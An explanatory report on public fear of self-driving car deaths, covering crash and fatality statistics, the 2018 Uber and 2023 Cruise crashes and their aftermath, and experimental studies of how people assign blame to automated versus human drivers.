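# Public fear of deaths caused by self-driving cars, and the safety statistics companies use to answer it

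## Self-driving cars, road deaths and how the two are counted

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. Waymo, the Alphabet company that began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and now carries passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Crashes involving self-driving cars attract attention that ordinary crashes rarely get. Two of them, an Uber test car's in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi's in 2023, were enough to lower public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Companies respond to public fear largely by publishing how often their cars crash per million miles and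 comparing that rate with human drivers'.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
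| 3 | Drives within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives within set conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Most of the public argument is about Levels 2 and 4. Driver assistance (Level 2), such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human supervises. An automated driving system (Level 4) does all the driving without needing a human to supervise, but only within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city in ordinary weather. A robotaxi is a car with an automated driving system that carries paying passengers. When a car on driver assistance runs somebody over, a human was supposed to be watching, whereas a robotaxi that does so may have had no human in it.

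News reports and surveys often merge driver assistance with self-driving, and the two are easy to confuse. Tesla sells cars with driver assistance to private owners and also runs robotaxis, some of which are the same Model Y that it sells. Companies also test Level 4 systems with a human operator at the wheel, as Uber did in 2018, so test cars don't fit neatly into either category. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of cars with any automation above Level 1, which includes both categories.

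Company announcements can add to the confusion. On December 2, 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. A survey that asks about "self-driving cars" without defining the term has the same problem, because each respondent has to decide whether it means a privately owned Tesla or a driverless taxi.

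### Who runs robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Herger counts 15 metropolitan areas with a Waymo service (*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

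Waymo reports 271.3 million cumulative rider-only miles through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million) and Los Angeles (67.1 million). The total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Waymo's term "rider-only" is slightly misleading, because it means that the car has no human driver, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Hubbard's California data show that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger.

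Tesla is growing fast from a much smaller base. On November 17, 2026, it had 1,507 driverless cars on the Texas register against Waymo's 1,321, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But registered cars are not necessarily in service, and Lambert reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) that in late October Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles nationally each week as Tesla's robotaxis. In early September, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven a total of just over one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, James reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026).

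Other companies also run automated cars, including Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Baidu in China. But no national rule requires American operators to report their mileage, and when Teoh and colleagues did their study, only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a comparison with human drivers. Most of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars is therefore about Waymo's cars and may not apply to other companies' cars.

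### Road deaths, as counts and as rates

An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, about a hundred a day, down from 39,254 in 2024. The 2025 estimate comes from *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that issued the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 a year earlier.

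Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Estimates differ. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated 1.34 million deaths for 2023, as Health Policy Watch reported in *World commits to cut traffic deaths*.

A death toll shows how much harm there is, but measuring how dangerous driving is also requires knowing how much people drive. Dividing deaths by distance driven gives a rate, which was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. In the first half of 2026, deaths fell by 2.5% while Americans drove 0.8% further, so the rate fell by more than the number of deaths.

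Professionals also confuse the number of road deaths with the rate. According to the WHO text, the global rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, but Health Policy Watch reported this as a fall in the number of deaths. Another version of the WHO text, in iRAP's *WHO new data*, says the number fell by 9%. Both percentages can be right, because the world's population grew by roughly a sixth in those years, so a 9% drop in the number of deaths is a drop of a little over 20% per person.

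When a fleet grows quickly, its crash count can rise while its crash rate falls. Teoh and colleagues read companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 of these in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The count nearly tripled, but the distance driven more than quadrupled, from 9.1 million to 40 million miles, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

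Raw totals from the Standing General Order are misleading because several companies may have to report the same crash, and because until June 2025 the order covered any physical contact, however slight. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, each filed a report on every Cruise incident. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which fell to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable narrative. That left 736, of which 159 met their test for a police-reportable crash. Counting every record as a police-reportable crash would therefore have overstated the number about tenfold. In June 2025 the regulator raised the threshold for reporting, so a fall in reports after that date may reflect only the new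 rule.

### The human fatal rate

To judge a fleet's record on deaths, one needs to know how often human drivers are in fatal crashes on similar roads. The IIHS study supplies the ingredients. Teoh and colleagues took police-reported crashes from the urban areas where Waymo drove, matched to the years in which it drove there: Phoenix from 2021, San Francisco from 2022, Los Angeles from 2023 and Austin in 2024. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers covered 221,992 million miles on the remaining roads and had 4,895 fatal crash involvements:

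4,895 ÷ 221,992 million miles ≈ 0.022 per million miles

That is one fatal crash involvement for every 45 million miles or so.

The IIHS figure of 0.022 involvements per million miles counts vehicles on city streets in crashes where somebody died, whoever was at fault. A two-car collision that kills one person is one death but two involvements. The national rate of 0.011 per million miles counts deaths on all roads, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's fatal crash involvements with 0.011 would hold the fleet to a standard about twice as strict as the one human drivers in those cities meet.

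The rate has two weaknesses. The official mileage for Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error, and Teoh and colleagues used the mileage unadjusted after checking that the change made little difference to their overall results. The human total also includes fast suburban roads. About a fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's. Because crashes at higher speeds are more likely to be fatal, the right figure for the streets that Waymo mostly used may be somewhat lower.

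Still, with a larger fleet there would be more deaths to report from self-driving cars than there are now, even if the cars were much safer than the ones people drive themselves. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter at the human rate would be in about one fatal crash a quarter. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each driving as far as its cars do today, they would cover about 250 million miles a quarter. Even at one-fifth of the human rate, they would be in about four fatal crashes a year.

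### Three kinds of death

The phrase "self-driving car death" can describe three different events:

- An automated car causes the death, by hitting someone it should have avoided or by setting off the crash.
- An automated car is present, but another road user causes the death.
- A car on driver assistance is in a fatal crash while a human is supposed to be supervising it.

Only a death that an automated car causes is evidence that the car drove badly. Automated cars seem to be blameless in most of the crashes they are involved in, at every level of severity. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, and possibly or probably was in the other ten. They based these judgments on short, often redacted narratives that the companies wrote.

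A death in Dallas on August 7, 2026 shows how a self-driving car can seem at fault just because it was involved in a crash. Police said a vehicle hit a man on Maple Avenue and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The local Fox station's story, Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026), names Waymo in its headline, but neither outlet's headline gives the make of the vehicle that hit the man first.

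A single crash can belong under two headings. In the 2023 Cruise crash, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which then dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. She survived, so the crash does not add to a count of deaths.

The dated record of deaths is short, and for the period since 2024 it is a minimum:

- **Automated system driving:** one death, in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when Uber's test car hit a pedestrian. A human operator was at the wheel, so the car was not driverless.
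- **Any Level 4 car in a fatal crash, July 2021 to December 2024:** none in the federal reports. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no company had left one out, since the press would hardly have missed it.
- **Robotaxi present, another vehicle struck first:** at least one death, in Dallas on August 7, 2026.

Deaths in crashes involving driver assistance need to be counted separately from those involving self-driving cars. The federal reporting order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so an investigation is still needed to determine whether the software or the driver failed.

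From July 2021 to December 2024, no driverless car was at fault for a death, because none was in a fatal crash. This is limited evidence of safety, because Waymo drove only about 50 million driverless miles in that time, and human drivers would have had roughly one fatal crash involvement over that distance. More than four-fifths of the rider-only miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026 came after the end of 2024. The police account of the Dallas death points to the driver who hit the man first, but it is not a formal finding. Such findings are slow, and federal investigators published their report on the Uber crash the year after it happened. The record supports the claim "never at fault" up to the end of 2024, but the claim needs to be checked against every fatal crash since.

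## The Uber and Cruise crashes and what followed

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian killed by a car with an automated driving system. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents and does not assign legal fault.

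### What Uber's software detected

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
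|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
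| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the type changed. So each time it relabeled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although it trained its human operators to watch for them.

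The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking. The delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms and give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

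The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the results look better, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard model also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. The car would probably have done better that night without Uber's modifications.

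### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, just before the software first detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity.

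The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. Footage from the car makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited at the same hour could see much further than the footage suggests. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

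The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also described her distraction as a typical result of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. This tendency gets stronger as the machine gets more reliable. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had done little to guard against this. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber went from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before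 the crash.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's failures to assess risks and supervise operators as contributing causes of the crash, and attributed them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it thought methamphetamine had possibly influenced.

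Uber's earlier crashes had given little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. They had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars, too, were mostly not at fault in their crashes. This pattern is encouraging, but Uber's cars showed it even while their software couldn't anticipate someone crossing in the middle of a block.

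### After Tempe

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. On March 26, Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. Before the end of the month, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum.

Arizona punished Uber but did not change its rules. An order the governor had signed 17 days before the crash let companies test with a human in the car without applying for approval. In November 2019, the NTSB criticised the state for still having no approval process that examined safety.

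Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now had two operators, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had also changed the software to keep a record of an object's past positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake even when that could only make a crash less severe. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, six months after the crash, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg.

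In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The Tempe crash weakened the programme, but it's hard to say, as Teoh and colleagues do, that it was enough to shut it down. The unit lasted more than two and a half years after the crash, and Uber sold it during the pandemic, when it was shedding several unprofitable businesses.

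### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against the signal and paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise later explained in a blog post that the car had classified the crash as a side impact rather than a frontal one. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor collision, which makes sense after a scrape with another car, but the system did not recognise that a person was trapped underneath.

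The Nissan's driver fled. The police report recorded traffic violations by both the driver and the pedestrian and concluded that the driver was "most at fault". Cruise said the crash was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its automated cars had injured a pedestrian.

Most of what is publicly known about Cruise's response comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator that January. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators. Their account is weaker on what officials saw and understood than on events documented in time-stamped messages.

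### What Cruise told the press

The press blamed only Cruise in its first headlines. The fire department had announced that a woman was pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had video showing that the Nissan had hit her first, and its executives became preoccupied with correcting the story. "We are under siege," one wrote to a colleague that night. Cruise staff showed reporters a 21-second clip that ended before the Cruise car dragged her.

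Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging at that point. That changed within hours:

- **3:45 a.m.** An engineer posted in the company's chat that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath it.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at which staff discussed the movement.
- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders considered whether to correct the company's public statement and decided to leave it as it was.

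Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". CNBC, ABC News and other outlets published versions of this statement. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer. The next day, Forbes published the claim that it had, attributing it to a local politician. This seems to have been the first public report of the dragging.

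### What Cruise told regulators

For officials, by contrast, Cruise staff planned to play the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and wait for questions rather than bring it up themselves. In three of the meetings on October 3, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Even with a good connection, the dragging was easy to miss, according to two people familiar with the video cited in Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

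One of those meetings was with NHTSA. Notes from Cruise's preparation describe the car's movement after the first impact as the "biggest issue candidly", and staff had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. Nobody asked, and the staff didn't mention the movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the meeting.

The Standing General Order required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but the report it filed on October 3 left out the dragging. In its ten-day update, Cruise said it had nothing new to add. A paralegal had drafted the first report without knowing about the dragging and filed the update without a lawyer reviewing it. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after GM pressed for a more careful review.

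Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Some evidence supports this. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging, and employees said they had openly discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies the same day. But this defence doesn't cover Cruise's statements to the press, because some of the communications staff who kept repeating the "complete stop" claim knew by then that it was false.

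### The suspension, the penalties and GM's withdrawal

On October 24, the day GM reported its quarterly earnings (Fortune, 2024), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees remembered playing the full version. Quinn Emanuel thought they probably had played it, or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw.

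The DMV acted because it found that Cruise had withheld information and that its cars were unsafe for the public. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company made large job cuts in December. In January 2024, Cruise disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating it, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

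The fines came later and were small for a company of GM's size:

- **June 2024:** $112,500, to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.
- **September 2024:** $1.5 million, to NHTSA.
- **November 2024:** $500,000, in a criminal case brought by the Justice Department. Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, which goes further than anything Quinn Emanuel had found.

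In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work and moved its engineers to driver assistance. GM said expanding the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. By then Cruise had resumed some driving with humans at the wheel, but it never reopened its driverless taxi service.

### Harm, conduct and concealment

Uber was testing on public roads again nine months after its car killed someone. Cruise never carried passengers in driverless cars again, even though the victim of its crash survived, so the severity of the harm does not explain the difference.

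The harm seems to explain the speed of the first response to the Uber crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, long before the NTSB published its findings about the software or the safety culture. Conduct mattered more later, when Uber rebuilt its testing programme and prosecutors charged the operator. Uber gave investigators comprehensive data from the trip, including evidence that reflected badly on the company, so concealment does not appear to have played a part.

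In Cruise's case, it is harder to separate the effects of the crash from those of the company's lack of openness, but the timing helps. Cruise kept its California permits for 22 days after a crash that was known to have seriously injured a woman, so the injury alone was not enough for the DMV to act. NHTSA had the full video from October 3. On October 16, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, which covered this crash and three other incidents. Because that investigation was about the cars' driving, Cruise would probably have faced both it and the recall even if it had been completely open.

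The three fines, by contrast, were all for what Cruise had reported or failed to report. None was for hitting or dragging the woman.

The suspension was the most important outcome, and its cause is the hardest to determine. Quinn Emanuel called it the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", meaning the way Cruise had dealt with regulators. That may be right, but the DMV might have suspended the permits even if it had heard about the dragging on the first morning. The software was dangerous in that situation, and Cruise's leaders had decided on October 3 to keep the fleet on the road while engineers worked on a fix. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. GM's withdrawal is less directly connected to the crash. It came 14 months later, and GM had commercial reasons to withdraw that would have existed without the crash.

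Cruise's concealment was also partly a response to the public reaction. The company counted 165 pieces of press coverage, more than for any previous incident, and its executives thought, correctly, that the early stories were unfair to them. They then became so intent on showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first that they left out what their own car did next.

Cruise lost its whole fleet's permits over a crash for which the police mainly blamed a human driver. It was still reasonable to stop all the cars until Cruise had fixed its software's mistake. Any Cruise car running the same software could have made that mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of how other drivers will behave.

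### The Dallas death

In August 2026, a human driver's SUV threw a pedestrian into a Waymo in Dallas. The San Francisco crash had begun in much the same way, but this time the victim died. The police account, as CBS News summarised it, does not indicate that the Waymo dragged him or did anything else wrong.

CBS nevertheless described him in its video label as struck by both "car and driverless Waymo", and neither its headline nor Ardary's mentions the SUV's driver. A full comparison with San Francisco would also require knowing whether that driver faced any penalty. In San Francisco, the police blamed the human driver, but Cruise bore the lasting consequences.

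The death does not seem to have slowed Waymo down, since two months later it still planned to have a much larger fleet.

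## How people judge a death caused by a machine and one caused by a driver

Comparing the San Francisco and Dallas crashes can't show whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers, because too much else differed between them. For example, Cruise had misled the press and regulators, and the driver who hit the woman first had fled. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing a crash, writing one version with a human driver and another with a machine, and giving each version to a different group of people. If the two groups assign different amounts of blame for the same harm, the difference is called a blame asymmetry.

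In most experiments, people blame a machine more than a human when only one of them is driving. But when a human and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more.

### How much each death counts

Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, measured something simpler than blame: how heavily a death counts when people choose between policies. They surveyed 412 people in The Hague and Delft in late April and early May 2018, a few weeks after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Respondents imagined the Netherlands in 2045, with fully automated cars making up half the traffic, and chose between three government policies at a time. For each policy, they saw four yearly outcomes:

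- deaths caused by conventional cars
- deaths from technical failures of automated cars, such as software bugs
- deaths from deliberate misuse of automated cars, such as hacking
- the average reduction in travel time

Huang and colleagues didn't ask whether one kind of death was worse than another. They worked it out from the trade-offs that people made.

About half the respondents first read that conventional cars currently cause 600 deaths a year in the Netherlands and automated cars cause none. In their choices, a death from a technical failure counted 1.54 times as much as a death caused by a conventional car, and a death from deliberate misuse counted 2.22 times as much.

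In an invented example of how the weight of 1.54 works, policy B leads to ten more deaths than policy A but fewer deaths from technical failures.

| | Conventional cars | Technical failures | Actual deaths | Weighted at 1.54 | Weighted at 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | 100 | 400 | 454 | 412 |
| Policy B | 350 | 60 | 410 | 442 | 417 |

At a weight of 1.54, people would tend to prefer policy B, even though it kills more people.

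The other half of the respondents read a forecast for 2045, presented as an expert's, instead of the current figures. It predicted between 80 and 170 deaths a year from technical failures and fewer deaths from conventional cars than today. These respondents gave a death from a technical failure only 1.12 times the weight of one caused by a conventional car, which is statistically indistinguishable from equal weight. At 1.12, policy A comes out ahead again. The same respondents still gave a death from deliberate misuse 1.71 times the weight of one caused by a conventional car.

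Huang and colleagues describe a reference-level effect, in which people judge a number of deaths against the number they are used to. An increase from 0 to 10 deaths is therefore much easier to notice than an increase from 600 to 610. If that is the main reason people give extra weight to deaths caused by automated cars, the extra weight should shrink as the cars become more common and kill more people, even if they get no safer.

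The evidence for this is only suggestive. About 41% of the people who read a forecast said they hadn't taken it into account. Huang and colleagues found no significant link between the number of deaths in the forecast and the weight people gave them when they analysed everyone together. The link appeared only after they left out the people who had ignored the forecast, who may have differed from the rest in other ways. A forecast may also lead people to think some deaths are unavoidable, and they could give the deaths less weight for that reason instead.

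The size of the extra weight is uncertain too. In an earlier Dutch experiment, Overakker (2017) estimated it at about 4 for software bugs and 5.5 for hacking. Huang and colleagues' sample was small, local and somewhat more male and educated than the population. They also included no comparable category for conventional cars, such as deaths caused by a driver deliberately running people over, so some of the extra weight on hacking may reflect a dislike of malice rather than of automation.

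### More blame for the machine

The best-known finding that people blame machines more harshly than drivers comes from Peng Liu and Yong Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (*Risk Analysis*, 2022). Participants read about an invented crash of a car that a human and an automated system drove together. Some read that the automated system had caused the crash, and others that the human had. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, the first group assigned more blame to the automated system and its manufacturer, and wanted more compensation for the victim. They also thought the crash was more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed.

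The two versions were not quite equivalent, however. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that Liu and Du described the automation's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". Participants may have been reacting to the kind of mistake as well as to who made it, since a malfunction suggests a defective product and everyone is inattentive sometimes.

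*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) made a cleaner comparison, because each car had one driver, either a human or a machine, and both made the same mistakes. In the first study, 198 people each read six stories about crashes. In the second, 317 people each read five. The situations were simple, complex (with more to keep track of) or novel, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to get around a stationary vehicle.

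People blamed the machine slightly more than the driver in both studies, although the second study's result for simple situations was inconclusive. The situation affected blame much more than whether a machine or a person was driving. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 for mistakes in complex ones.

Professional judges show the same tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors. In both versions, the same company owned the taxi, and the judges were told that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

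In one study, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. They assigned the taxi more of the fault when it was driving itself than when a person was driving. In another study, 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering after the taxi company had accepted full liability. They awarded more when the taxi had been driving itself, although the injuries were identical.

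Some of the human drivers in the first study had names, such as Brad or Bonnie, which may have won them a little sympathy. That sympathy can't explain the result of the second study, where the judges were putting a value on the victim's pain rather than deciding who was at fault.

A self-driving car can also be blamed for a crash that someone else caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused the collision. Participants who had been driving blamed the other car, while those in a self-driving car blamed their own. Participants in a study by Liu, Du and Xu found crashes involving self-driving cars less acceptable even when a third party was at fault. The headlines about the Dallas death fit this pattern.

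### More blame for the human

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot roughly fits the case where a machine drives and a human supervises, as did Uber's test car in Tempe.

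In the most important stories, the first driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver on a scale of 0 to 100. In all five studies, they gave the human more blame than the machine:

| Study | Participants | Type of story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
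| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion because the polling company YouGov drew a nationally representative American sample for it. It also had the smallest difference. The machine scored about 66 and the human 2.6 points higher, so people held both responsible, but the human slightly more.

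The machine's score was much lower when it had a human partner. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 75.6 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. A machine that made the same mistake under human supervision scored 59.5, and one that was supervising a human scored 48.5. The presence of a second driver who also made a mistake isn't enough to explain the difference, because machines that shared the car with another machine still scored 68 in the first study. However, people may have thought of the two machines as a single system.

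Awad and colleagues worry that juries will blame manufacturers too little when a human was supposed to be supervising. They point out that the press concentrated on the human after the Uber crash and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. They ran their first three studies before the Uber crash, so coverage of it can't have influenced those results. But the Uber crash is weak evidence of bias, because the operator's phone was streaming a television show and people had good reason to blame her.

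Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, looked at whether people excuse a driver who was supervising an automated car but had little chance to react. Their 250 participants read about a car that drove itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention in some versions and using the entertainment system or daydreaming in others.

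On a 100-point scale, participants rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, even though they understood that distraction made drivers less able to respond. This was true whether the drivers had chosen to look at a screen or their minds had wandered. Overall, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

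Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study seem to have made no allowance for automation complacency, which the NTSB saw in the Uber operator's distraction. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023), participants divided responsibility more evenly. They held a test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but still gave the manufacturer some of the blame.

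### What people expect each kind of driver to notice

Zhang and colleagues found a case in which people blamed a human driver more than a machine, even though each drove alone. In their first experiment, 206 people in the United Kingdom imagined riding in a car through six emergencies. Half read that the driver was an experienced human and half that it was an advanced computer system, each with an "impeccable safety record". Each emergency ended in a near miss, a collision without injuries or a collision with injuries.

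In five of the six emergencies, participants blamed the machine more than the human driver. The difference was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation between participants, and it disappeared when the car narrowly avoided a collision. In the sixth emergency, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human driver more.

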